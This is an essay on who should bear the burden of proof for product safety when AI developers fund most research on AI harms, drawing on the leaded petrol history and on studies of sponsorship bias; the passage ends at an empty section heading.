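# Who should bear the burden of proof when AI developers fund most of the research on AI harms

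## What does it mean to bear the burden of proof for a product's safety?

The burden of proof is the rule that determines which side loses when the evidence on a disputed question is missing or inconclusive. Lawyers developed it for trials, but the same problem arises whenever someone has to decide about a product before its effects on people are certain. A product whose safety is in doubt stays off the market if the maker carries the burden, and stays on sale if the public carries it, whether through a regulator or through injured people who sue. The makers of leaded petrol and their critics fought over this choice in 1925. The same choice now arises with artificial intelligence, where AI developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train and sell general-purpose AI models) pay for much of the research on their products' dangers and hold most of the data.

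New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* uses a definition from Black's Law Dictionary that covers two situations, one where nobody has any evidence and one where the answer is too hard to find. Both are common with new products, because no one has done the study or because several studies conflict. Radford's *Statistical Error and Legal Error* quotes US Supreme Court Justice O'Connor on libel suits. She observed that some inquiries will never establish whether a statement was true, and that "it is in those cases that the burden of proof is dispositive".

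### Who must convince, and how strongly

The standard of proof, which is separate from the burden, is how strong the evidence must be for the side carrying the burden to win. An English or American civil court requires a claim to be more probable than not, while a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A legislature can change either the burden or the standard without changing the other, but the combination matters more than either part. A maker that only has to show its product is plausibly safe may have an easier time than one whose critics only need modest evidence of danger.

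Nobody can prove that a product carries no risk, but a maker can sometimes prove that the risk is below a stated figure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires this kind of proof. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

Lawyers further split the burden into a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, illustrate the split with a murder trial. A defendant who pleads self-defence has to produce some evidence of it, though very little is enough. The prosecution then has to persuade the court that the killing was not self-defence, so the two duties on this question fall on opposite sides. Prakken and Sartor add a "tactical" burden, which no law assigns. After one side has produced good evidence,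 the other risks losing if it stays silent. The tactical burden can shift back and forth many times, while the duty to persuade stays with the side the law assigned it to.

Regulators can use the same split. A law might require a manufacturer to run tests and hand over the results, but leave the agency to prove that the product is dangerous. Or it might leave both the testing and the proof to the agency. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 came close to this, as Sachs (2011) described it at the time in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. The Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical, and the Act required no routine risk assessment. Basic toxicity data did not exist for the vast majority of chemicals in cookware, toys and food packaging. A manufacturer under such a rule has little reason to look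 for evidence that its product is harmful.

### Four roles

Arguments about industry research often conflate four roles: paying for research, carrying it out, holding the data, and having to persuade the decision-maker. Suppose a user sues an AI developer, alleging that its chatbot made an illness worse. A charity has paid for a study of the effect, a university team has carried it out, the developer holds the conversation logs, and the user has to persuade the court. Changing who fills one role does not change who fills the others. Publicly funding the university team would not give it access to the logs. A law that made the developer prove its chatbot safe would not by itself bring in an independent researcher, since the developer could meet its burden with its own studies.

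One party can also hold several of these roles at once. AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for testing a model and deciding whether to release it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that under these frameworks, the developer selects the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are enough. This gives the developer a fifth role, as the decision-maker someone was supposed to persuade.

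### Two errors and a rule

Whoever decides whether a product can be sold may err by holding back a harmless one or by allowing a harmful one. Statisticians would call the first error a false positive and the second a false negative. With the evidence fixed, more caution means more false positives and fewer false negatives, so no level of caution avoids both.

How much evidence of harm should be enough, then? Let *p* be the probability that the product is harmful, *B* the loss from holding back a harmless product, and *H* the loss from selling a harmful one. Restricting the product is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected loss from restriction is (1 − *p*) × *B*. Allowing it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected loss from allowing it is *p* × *H*. Restriction is the cheaper course when

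*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, that is, when *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If selling a harmful product (*H*) is nine times as bad as losing a harmless one (*B*), the threshold for restriction is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A regulator should then restrict a product that has an 11% chance of being harmful, even though it is very probably fine. Someone who requires 95% certainty of harm before any restriction is in effect claiming that losing a harmless product is nineteen times as bad as selling a harmful one. That could be true of some products, perhaps a drug for an otherwise fatal disease, but it is an odd default.

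The economist Talbot Page worked this out for chemicals in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation* (1983), using a hypothetical drug against nausea in pregnancy that may cause birth defects. Ten million women take it, and each values the relief at $30 more than it costs to supply, for a total benefit of $300 million. If the drug causes defects, it injures 1,000 children at $1 million each, a total of $1 billion. It would still relieve nausea, so the net loss *H* is $700 million, and the threshold is 300/(300 + 700), or 30%. A court that puts the probability of harm at 45% should therefore find against the manufacturer, even though the drug is more likely than not to be harmless.

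Page was arguing with the legal scholar Richard Posner, who held that the two errors cost about the same in ordinary civil cases, which would make "more likely than not" the right test. That looks true within a single lawsuit, because $1 million goes to the wrong party either way. But the verdict also affects which drugs manufacturers will sell in future, where one error denies relief to millions of women and the other injures a thousand children. Those losses are equal only if the total harm is twice the benefit. Page seems clearly right on this point.

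The same formula appears in criminal law, with convicting the innocent in place of *B* and acquitting the guilty in place of *H*. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, a philosophy handout, lists some objections to the formula, including that a court cannot find a person partly liable in proportion to the odds. This objection applies less to regulators, who can order a warning label, an age limit or a limited release, each with its own threshold. A label has little downside if the product turns out to be harmless, so modest evidence can justify one if it would prevent a fair share of the harm.

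A regulator can make a subtler mistake when it is unsure of the probability itself. Say the threshold for restricting a product is 10%, and the regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that the risk is 2% and a 40% chance that it is 30%. The average is 13.2%, so the rule favours restriction. But if the regulator asks whether the risk is "more likely than not" above 10%, the answer is no, and the product stays on sale. Page warned that asking the question this way tends to make regulation too lax whenever the possible harm is large compared with the benefit.

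### Where the probability comes from

If *p* were trustworthy, the burden of proof would hardly matter, because the decision-maker would compare *p* with the threshold no matter who had supplied the evidence. But the formula doesn't specify how to estimate *p*. Suppose ten studies of a product would together lead a regulator to put the risk at 15%, but the maker publishes only the seven most favourable, which suggest 5%. If the threshold is 10%, the regulator would restrict the product after seeing all ten studies but allow it after seeing only the published seven.

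Courts have already faced a version of this problem with software. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) examined disputes over TrueAllele, a program that prosecutors use to interpret DNA samples. In 2015 a California appeal court refused to let a defendant's experts see the program's source code, partly because peer-reviewed validation studies already existed. In 2021 a New Jersey court granted access in another case, noting that the program's developer, who had a financial interest in it, had written six of the seven studies. The defence in that case could also cite a similar program, whose owner had earlier been ordered by a federal court to produce its code. An audit of that code found a design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt, which nobody could have detected from the documentation.

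New Jersey was an exception. Cen and colleagues counted 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to TrueAllele's code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. They describe a "Catch-22" in which outsiders must justify a request for access with information they can get only through access. Courts and litigators also lack experts without conflicts of interest with technology companies, according to a commentary by J. Nathan Matias and Jonathon Penney summarised in Tech Policy Press' *Bridging the Gap Between Litigation and Science*.

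It is hard to derive a probability from the evidence that AI developers volunteer. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on how they manage AI risks. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls made a difference in practice.

The formula also treats the amount of evidence as fixed, but the burden of proof helps determine how much evidence there is. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard legal scholar, notes that organisations set proof burdens for product launches just as courts do for lawsuits, and that the familiar trade-off between the two errors covers only what happens after the decision. The burden also affects what makers do beforehand. If missing evidence counts against a maker, it has a reason to commission studies that it would otherwise have a reason to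 avoid, though this doesn't make the studies honest.

### Precaution and its costs

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to decide in advance who should lose when the evidence is uncertain. It has a weak and a strong form, and people who argue about it often have different forms in mind.

Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992, states a weak form of the precautionary principle. It holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for postponing cost-effective measures. A government may therefore act before it has proof of harm, but nobody has to prove safety. The *Wingspread Statement*, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, states a strong form, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with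 a threatening activity rather than on the public. For products, this reversed burden requires the maker to show that a product is acceptably safe before selling it or continuing to sell it.

The standard objection is that precaution can also cause harm, including deaths. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak form of the principle as a truism but rejects the strong form as "literally paralyzing", because regulation and inaction both create risks. Long testing keeps bad drugs from patients, but it also keeps good ones from them. A ban on nuclear power may increase the use of coal. In Sunstein's most telling example, a proposal to cut the permitted level of arsenic in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between five and about 110 lives annually. The head of the Environmental Protection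 Agency worried that the expense would close local water systems and push people onto private wells with higher arsenic levels.

Sachs replies that this objection is aimed at a caricature. In the version Sachs defends, the burden moves only for serious threats, and the law can let the maker meet it by proving that the benefits outweigh the risks. This reply seems logically sufficient. Sunstein's objection defeats any rule that counts *H* but sets *B* at zero, because the threshold then also falls to zero and the faintest suspicion would be enough to ban anything. The objection is much weaker against a reversed burden that keeps *B* in the calculation. The size of *B* for a given product remains an open question, and the maker usually has the best information on that too.

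### What counts as harm from AI

An AI harm, as used here, is any serious loss that people suffer because of what an AI system does or how someone uses it. The injured person may be a user, such as a patient who follows a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, but is often someone who never chose to use the system. Cen and colleagues discuss a Wisconsin defendant whose sentencing judge saw a risk score from a proprietary program, and a visa applicant whose file Canadian officials had viewed through software that displays a risk score. The most severe possible harms are catastrophes, such as an attack on essential infrastructure that an AI model made feasible, or a system that its operators can no longer control. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses an engineering definition of a safety-critical system, one whose failure could kill people or significantly damage property, and finds that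 the most advanced AI models meet it in some uses.

No single threshold works for all of these. If a chatbot feature would do about as much harm if unsafe as it would bring benefit if safe, *H* roughly equals *B* and the threshold is about 50%. For a model whose misuse could do a thousand times as much harm as its absence would, the threshold is about 0.1%, and no developer or critic can currently measure a probability that small with any confidence.

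## How did the makers of leaded petrol control the evidence, and what ended it?

When leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, nobody knew how likely it was to harm the public. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey, the companies behind it, paid for most of the early research and successfully argued that sales should continue until somebody proved a hazard. American regulators did not begin forcing lead out of petrol until the 1970s.

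### The additive and the first studies

An engine gets more work from its petrol if the piston compresses the fuel and air harder before the spark. But at high compression, ordinary petrol burns too fast and the engine "knocks", as Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, explained to officials (U.S. Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925). On 9 December 1921, his laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon prevented the knock. A penny's worth treated a gallon, according to Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005). Thomas Midgley, who led the work, calculated in 1923 that the additive could earn about $36 million a year.

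Lead was already a well-known poison. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that lead dust from exhausts would probably hang low over busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, used letters in government archives to reconstruct what happened next. One senior official wanted the Service to run experiments, but the head of the division responsible objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use of the petrol should show whether it was dangerous. He suggested getting the data from industry. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont whether anyone had considered the public's health, Midgley replied that the companies had considered it seriously. He said they had "no actual experimental data", but he was confident that nobody would be able to detect the lead in an average street.

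General Motors expected the public to distrust a purely private study, so it paid the US Bureau of Mines to do the study. The Bureau supplied the laboratories and the government's name. In the first agreement, of September 1923, the Bureau promised not to give progress reports to the press but remained fairly free to publish its final conclusions. By June 1924 it had to send manuscripts to the company for "comment and criticism". Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, General Motors' new joint venture for selling the additive, asked for "comment, criticism, and approval", and the Bureau agreed, which let Ethyl veto a government study of its own product. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their letters to one another, in case a leak to the newspapers alarmed people.

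Then so many workers died that the companies could not keep the deaths quiet. Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 men in Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant at Bayway, New Jersey, died, and 35 more had tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Men had already died at the DuPont and General Motors plants. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) puts the total at 13 to 15 known deaths, though other counts are higher. Workers called the DuPont plant "the House of the Butterflies" because so many of their colleagues hallucinated insects. Midgley, who had taken a long holiday in Florida about a year earlier to recover from lead poisoning, blamed careless workers and washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters.

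The Bureau of Mines released its preliminary findings the day after the fifth death at Bayway. It had exposed animals to exhaust fumes and found no sign of danger to the public. Critics replied that the Bureau had used too few animals for too short a time. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, was among those who noticed that it had also kept the cages well ventilated and prevented any build-up of lead dust, the hazard Clark had warned about two years before.

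The critics made mistakes too. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and the most outspoken of them, at first believed that the public would be exposed to the same undiluted compound that had driven the refinery workers mad. Kovarik points out in *The Ethyl conflict & the media* that motorists were buying a blend diluted about 1,000 to one. The companies were right that factory deaths were weak evidence of the risk on the street. But the serious worry was that lead would accumulate over many years, and nobody had studied that.

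New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. In early 1925 the *American Journal of Public Health* ran an unsigned editorial reporting that the evidence from health officials supported "complete safety" for the public. Readers did not know that it was written by Emery Hayhurst, a paid consultant to Ethyl who was also a respected specialist at the Ohio Department of Health and sat on the journal's editorial committee. Hayhurst advised the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group opposed to leaded petrol, and secretly passed its criticisms to the government so that officials could prepare their replies. In a private letter that May he agreed with a colleague who thought lead did not belong in the human body, but added that human progress could not go on under such restrictions. The journal's editors learned of his role sixty years later from Rosner and Markowitz's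 article, and published what Rosner (2026) describes as essentially an apology.

### Two rules for an uncertain product

Cumming called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925. He told the delegates that no federal law would let the Public Health Service act against leaded petrol even if it proved harmful, and that the Bureau of Mines had done the earlier study because the Service had no money for one. Ethyl had already suspended distribution on 5 May, so in practice the delegates were discussing whether sales should resume.

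Robert Kehoe, a medical scientist at the University of Cincinnati and an industry consultant, said in a speech on the companies' behalf that distribution would stop "from that moment" if anyone could show "an actual hazard". But he argued that nobody should discard so useful a material "on the basis of opinion". His position that leaded petrol should stay on sale until its critics prove an actual hazard later became known as the Kehoe rule. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reprints the speech and traces its influence.

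Kehoe's promise left the burden of proof with the public and set a high standard, since a strong suspicion or a serious risk would not count as an actual hazard. He did not say who would judge the evidence or who would pay to collect it, and no one could have enforced the promise.

M. DeM. Touart, medical director of a New York hospital that had treated survivors from Bayway, argued for the opposite rule. He told the conference that the petrol was "under suspicion" and should stay off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. His reason was that some of his 39 patients had lead in their stools but no symptoms a doctor could find, so counting sick people would miss some of the poisoned. Henderson wrote in a private letter to the Bureau of Mines that nobody should introduce such a substance for general use "until it is proved harmless". At the conference he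 predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

Taken literally, Touart and Henderson's demand was for proof of zero risk, which is impossible. Kehoe's demand for proof of harm had the reverse problem, because a determined defender can find some uncertainty in any study of harm. Neither side said what level of risk would settle the matter.

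Most of the public health officials present did not want a ban. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that the statistics of the large cities gave a health commissioner no grounds for stopping sales. Hayhurst argued that 27 months of public use should have produced some visible poisonings. Haven Emerson of Columbia University had already objected to the industry's use of deaths to measure the hazard, because it left out disabilities among survivors. Rosner and Markowitz, who sympathise with the critics, report that most of the profession wanted overwhelming evidence of harm before any ban. So industry did not simply impose the Kehoe rule on unwilling doctors. A federal health official had reasoned in much the same way in 1922.

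The companies also had an advantage in arguing how much would be lost by giving up a harmless product. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that, as far as science knew, tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could prevent knocking. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl at the conference, called it an "apparent gift of God". But Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on a blend containing 30% alcohol, and in 1922 he had published a paper noting that alcohol and benzene also reduced knocking. The conference ended after one day, and the *New York World* reported that the organisers had meant to hear from people with rival additives but decided at the last minute that this was outside its remit.

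Kovarik shows convincingly that the companies misled the conference about whether alternatives existed. It is less clear how good the alternatives were. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* includes an account in which Midgley said alcohol from farm waste cost two dollars a gallon, while the Ford Motor Company reported 10 to 20 cents for alcohol in 1925. Benzene, another alternative, later turned out to cause cancer. The delegates never had an open discussion, which might have settled some of this.

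### The publicly funded study

The critics won some concessions from the conference, which asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts to investigate and report by 1 January 1926 if possible. The resolution required that the investigation "be paid for exclusively out of public funds" and that the experts present their results at a second public conference with labour represented. The committee included David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, who had told the conference that it had heard clear evidence of a hazard.

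The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes the study's design. The investigators had only about seven months, too little time to expose new subjects and wait for effects, so they looked for men who had already spent a long time around leaded petrol. They found them in south-western Ohio, where the fuel had first come into general use, and examined 252 men in five groups.

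| Group | Men | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Drivers using ordinary petrol |
| B | 77 | Drivers using leaded petrol |
| C | 21 | Garage workers and petrol handlers, ordinary petrol |
| D | 57 | Garage workers and petrol handlers, leaded petrol |
| E | 61 | Industrial workers with a known lead hazard |

Group E was there to check that the tests could detect lead in men who were certainly absorbing it. If they could not, a clean result among the drivers would mean nothing. Doctors looked for stippled red blood cells, a sign of lead absorption. They also measured the lead in the men's faeces and tested the strength of their wrists and fingers. Other staff sampled the dust and air in garages.

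The study was a sensible way to look quickly for obvious poisoning, but all the subjects were adult men, and none of the drivers could have used leaded petrol for much more than two years. It could not detect a disease that took ten years to appear or that affected only children.

The inquiry was publicly funded, but it also relied on the company's data. The investigators thanked Graham Edgar, an Ethyl scientist, among others, for help with their method of measuring lead. Kovarik reports that Reid Hunt, a committee member, based his estimate of the public's exposure on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead apparently stayed inside the engine. His estimate was about 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. By the 1960s the air in American cities held more than 1 microgram, at least fifty times as much. Growth in traffic explains some of that gap, but lead left in an engine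 also escapes eventually.

The investigators found some stippled cells but no outward signs of lead poisoning among the men exposed to leaded petrol. In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. The second conference adopted the report unanimously, and the attendance list includes Hamilton and the director of the Workers' Health Bureau.

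The committee wrote that widespread use of leaded petrol might create conditions very different from those it had studied, and that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body caused chronic disease in susceptible people. It insisted that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

Sales resumed in mid-1926, but the Public Health Service did no further studies of the kind the committee wanted. Kehoe explained in 1928 that, since there was no evidence of immediate danger, it had seemed better to continue the research "at the expense of the industry most concerned". The committee's caveats disappeared from public discussion. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the grounds that it was "entirely safe" for motorists and the public.

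### The Kettering Laboratory

Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors gave $130,000 to set up the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, with Kehoe as its director. The industry built and equipped the laboratory, financed most of its research and paid Kehoe's salary, except for one dollar a year from the university. He was also Ethyl's medical director until 1958. Kehoe, Thamann and Cholak state in the introduction to *An Appraisal of the Lead Hazards* that they had been reporting their studies to Ethyl since 1925.

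None of this was secret. Kehoe boasted to the university's president that his laboratory was "the only source of new information" on health standards for lead. The companies had promised to stop if someone demonstrated a hazard, but they employed nearly everyone who could demonstrate one, so the Kehoe rule could hardly ever take effect.

Kehoe's defence of leaded petrol rested on three scientific claims.

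Kehoe's first claim was that lead is a natural part of the human body. In Dayton, he compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men in the same plant who did not, and found lead in both groups. Critics objected that everyone in the plant was breathing the same air, so he tested the residents of a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead in them as well. He also found lead in the pottery they cooked in and ate from, but dismissed this.

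The second claim was that, in most conditions, the body excretes about as much lead as it takes in. Kehoe based this on experiments in which volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months or even years. If so, lead from ordinary exposure would not build up to a dangerous level.

The third claim was that lead is harmless below a threshold, which Kehoe put at about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. On this view, a person either had lead poisoning, with symptoms a doctor could recognise, or did not, and the public was safe because its exposure was far below the threshold.

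The first claim mattered most, because if the "unexposed" people in a study also carry a lot of lead, they may be about as unhealthy as the exposed ones, and the study will find no effect. Bellinger and Bellinger (2006) describe a 1972 study with this flaw. The exposed children averaged 58 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood and the control children 38, with some controls as high as 55. The two groups had similar developmental problems, so the author blamed poor parenting and deprivation rather than lead.

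*Round and Round It Goes* (Berney, 1993) notes that researchers spent much of the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s refuting Kehoe's ideas. They had to show that the lead in the environment came from industry, that it accumulated in people, and that the amount in the body was a sign of poisoning.

### Patterson's measurements and Needleman's teeth

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was trying to work out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. Lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified reagents, where the staff wore gowns and masks. There he could measure far smaller amounts of lead than Kehoe could, and he realised that lead contamination was everywhere.

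In 1965 Patterson published an estimate that the air had contained about 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre before industry. By 1965 city air contained more than 1 microgram, about 2,000 times the natural level. (Kovarik puts the increase at 1,000 times for the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere.) Patterson also estimated that Americans carried roughly 100 times as much lead in their bodies as was natural. He said the lead levels that Kehoe called "normal" were only "typical". Later work on mummies, deep-sea fish and Greenland ice supported him.

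Patterson had disproved the claim that the lead in modern Americans was natural. He had also undermined the other two claims, because every person Kehoe had used as a baseline was heavily contaminated. But he had no data on illness, and he inferred from the quantities of lead that the public was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the biology and recommended publishing the paper so that everyone could see its faults.

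Kehoe and Patterson testified a week apart to a Senate subcommittee in June 1966. Senator Edmund Muskie asked Kehoe whether he was certain that lead did no harm below the level of recognised poisoning. Kehoe replied that he had more experience in the field "than anyone else alive". Patterson argued that the harm from a poison increases continuously with the dose, with no sudden step between health and sickness. He also attacked the Public Health Service for working with the lead industry to decide whether the public was in danger.

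Patterson suffered for this, by his own account. In a 1992 letter to Needleman, he recalled that people from Ethyl had visited him and tried to buy him off with research money. After he refused, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute both declined to renew his contracts, and trustees of his university pressed his department to dismiss him. The sequence suggests retaliation, though the evidence for the motive is mostly Patterson's word. The Institute's contract also shows that an oil industry body had been funding the man who did most to discredit Kehoe.

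Industry influence outlasted Kehoe's monopoly. The National Academy of Sciences left Patterson out when it prepared its 1972 report on airborne lead, and took on consultants from DuPont, Ethyl and the Kettering Laboratory. A DuPont scientist drafted the section on effects in adults. The report found no conclusive evidence that airborne lead below 2 micrograms per cubic metre contributed to lead in the blood.

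Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, supplied the evidence of harm that Patterson lacked. He and his colleagues collected teeth from about 2,500 primary school children, because teeth record past lead exposure much better than blood does, and compared the lead in them with the children's performance at school. They reported in 1979 that every measure of performance got worse as lead increased, even after allowing for social class and other differences between families. If this was right, lead was damaging children whom no doctor would have diagnosed with lead poisoning, and Kehoe's threshold was far too high.

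In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, an accusation that advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) eventually dismissed. In 1991 Needleman faced a misconduct inquiry at the National Institutes of Health, which also cleared him. According to Kovarik, that inquiry began with a suggestion from a law firm representing Ethyl. Kovarik is firmly on Needleman's side, but critics had good reason to scrutinize the study, since poor children tend to have both more lead exposure and worse schools. The best reason to believe the result is that researchers in other countries later found the same thing.

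### How the law changed

The United States began removing lead from petrol before Needleman published his 1979 study, at first because of other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in three of these from car exhausts, and General Motors favoured doing this with a catalytic converter. General Motors had invented leaded petrol but had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. It now needed drivers to stop using leaded petrol, because lead ruins the platinum inside a converter.

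The converter alone would have phased lead out slowly, as people replaced old cars. The EPA wanted to go faster on health grounds. The Act allowed it to restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 it ordered refineries to cut the lead in petrol in stages, from an average of 2.2 grams per gallon to 0.5 grams by 1979, and Ethyl sued.

The main question in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* was how much the agency had to prove. The evidence in the mid-1970s was suggestive but incomplete, so the EPA would probably lose if the law's phrase "will endanger" required proof that leaded exhaust was already causing harm. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington set the rules aside in late 1974 as "arbitrary and capricious", but the full court reversed that decision in March 1976. It held that Congress had meant the provision to be precautionary, and that the EPA could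 act without first proving actual harm, because people are endangered when they are exposed to a risk, even if no one has been hurt yet.

The court did not adopt Henderson's rule. The EPA still had to justify its restrictions, and Ethyl did not have to prove its product safe, so the burden of proof stayed where Kehoe had put it in 1925. But the EPA no longer had to show an actual hazard. It only had to make a reasonable case that a risk existed, and that lower standard was enough to decide the matter.

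J. F. Cole, defending lead in 1975, wrote that people who wanted industry to prove it safe never defined "proof", and that nobody can be absolutely certain that any substance is safe. Cole concluded that ignorance justified more research but not strict limits. The first two points are correct, but they are an argument for specifying an acceptable level of risk, as reactor regulators do, and the conclusion about limits doesn't follow from them. The industry had also spent fifty years asking for proof of an "actual hazard" without defining that either.

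### What happened when the lead was gone

The EPA cut the limit on lead in petrol to 0.5 grams per gallon in July 1985 and to 0.1 grams in January 1986. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996 but still allowed it for uses such as aircraft and racing cars. Most of Europe had stopped using leaded petrol in road vehicles by 2000, and nearly every country had by 2012.

In the late 1970s the median American preschool child had 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and 88% were above 10, the level at which the Centers for Disease Control later advised concern. By 2006 the average was under 2 and fewer than 2% were above 10. Restrictions on lead paint and other sources caused some of this decline. But a national survey from 1976 to 1980 found that blood lead fell almost exactly in step with the lead in petrol, and Bellinger and Bellinger write that researchers didn't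 fully appreciate how much exhaust fumes mattered until then.

The clearest evidence on the question the 1925 conference had debated came from withdrawing leaded petrol. As exposure fell, scientists could for the first time use a large number of children with fairly low lead levels as a comparison. With these better controls, they found damage at lower and lower doses. Keeping leaded petrol on sale until someone proved harm had therefore prevented scientists from collecting the evidence they needed to prove it.

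The damage was large, although the loss to each child was usually small. A five-point fall in a population's average IQ would be hard to notice in any individual, but it roughly doubles the number of people scoring 70 or below and halves the number scoring 130 or above. Bellinger and Bellinger cite an estimate that the reduction in blood lead between 1976 and 1999 brought an economic benefit of $110 billion to $319 billion for each year's group of two-year-olds, though this covers lead from all sources. The World Bank estimated in 1996 that phasing out leaded petrol saved more than ten times as much in health care as the switch cost.

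### How far to trust this history

Most people who have written about leaded petrol have a stake in the argument. Rosner discloses that he testifies for plaintiffs in lawsuits over industrial pollution and diseases caused by lead and other substances. Needleman was a party to the dispute he describes. These stakes matter most for claims about motive, such as why Patterson lost his contracts, and much less for the main facts about the 1920s. Ethyl's power of veto appears in the Bureau of Mines' correspondence, and the government printed the 1926 study at the time, including its design and its results for individual subjects.

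It is harder to know whether public funding after 1926 would have revealed the harm much earlier. The committee was right to ask for continued monitoring as use of the fuel spread. Government scientists had already measured lead in garage air and in people. If they had repeated those measurements every few years, they would probably have seen exposure rising long before 1961, when the Public Health Service surveyed the air of three cities.

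Finding the injury to children would have been much harder. Doctors thought a patient either had lead poisoning or did not, and the idea of damage without symptoms was new even in the 1970s. The independent doctors who studied poisoned children in the 1950s still regarded 50 to 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as normal. Patterson found the global contamination by accident, while working on a geology problem that no health agency would have thought to fund as a way to detect it.

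Americans also did not always act on evidence once they had it. Berney reports that by 1934 nine countries had restricted lead paint based on published cases of poisoned children. The United States did not limit lead in household paint to a trace until 1977, although the poisoning was far more obvious than any caused by petrol. In 1926, changing the burden of proof would probably have mattered more than changing who funded the research. If Ethyl had needed to show that its product was acceptably safe for the general public over many years, a seven-month study of 252 men would not have been enough, as the committee itself had said.

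## Does the source of the money change what studies find?

The source of the money usually does change what studies find. Leaded petrol is a single case, and people retell it partly because the companies turned out to be wrong. A fairer test is to collect all the studies of a product that can be found, sort them by who paid, and compare what they reported. Researchers have done this for drugs, tobacco, plastics, food and mobile phones. Most of these comparisons found sponsorship bias, a systematic difference between the results or conclusions of studies paid for by an interested party and those of other studies. The difference is moderate in drug trials and often much larger in research on harm, though the evidence there is weaker.

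### Drug and device trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 systematic review of medical research by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, assembled the largest body of evidence. It covers 75 papers, each of which compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the sponsor's product worked (a risk ratio of 1.27). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favour a product, that ratio means about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies do. For the studies' overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34, which would raise 50 in every 100 to 67.

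The first figure is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.17 to 1.37. The estimate has also changed little since an earlier edition, which covered 48 papers and put the ratio at 1.24, according to AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*.

Only four of the papers had usable figures on harms. Their combined ratio was 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93. Sponsored studies might therefore be anywhere from a third less likely than others to almost three times as likely to report reassuring results on harm. Cochrane rated this evidence very low in quality. So the best review in the field doesn't establish whether a sponsor's studies understate the dangers of its product, which is the question that matters most for AI.

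Careless methods do not explain the results on efficacy. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry and non-industry studies in how well they randomised patients, concealed who would get which treatment, followed patients up or reported the outcomes they had planned to measure. Industry studies were better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received what), but their conclusions matched their results less often (a ratio of 0.83). Someone using a standard quality checklist to screen out biased studies would therefore keep the sponsored ones, and might even prefer them.

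### The same drugs with different sponsors

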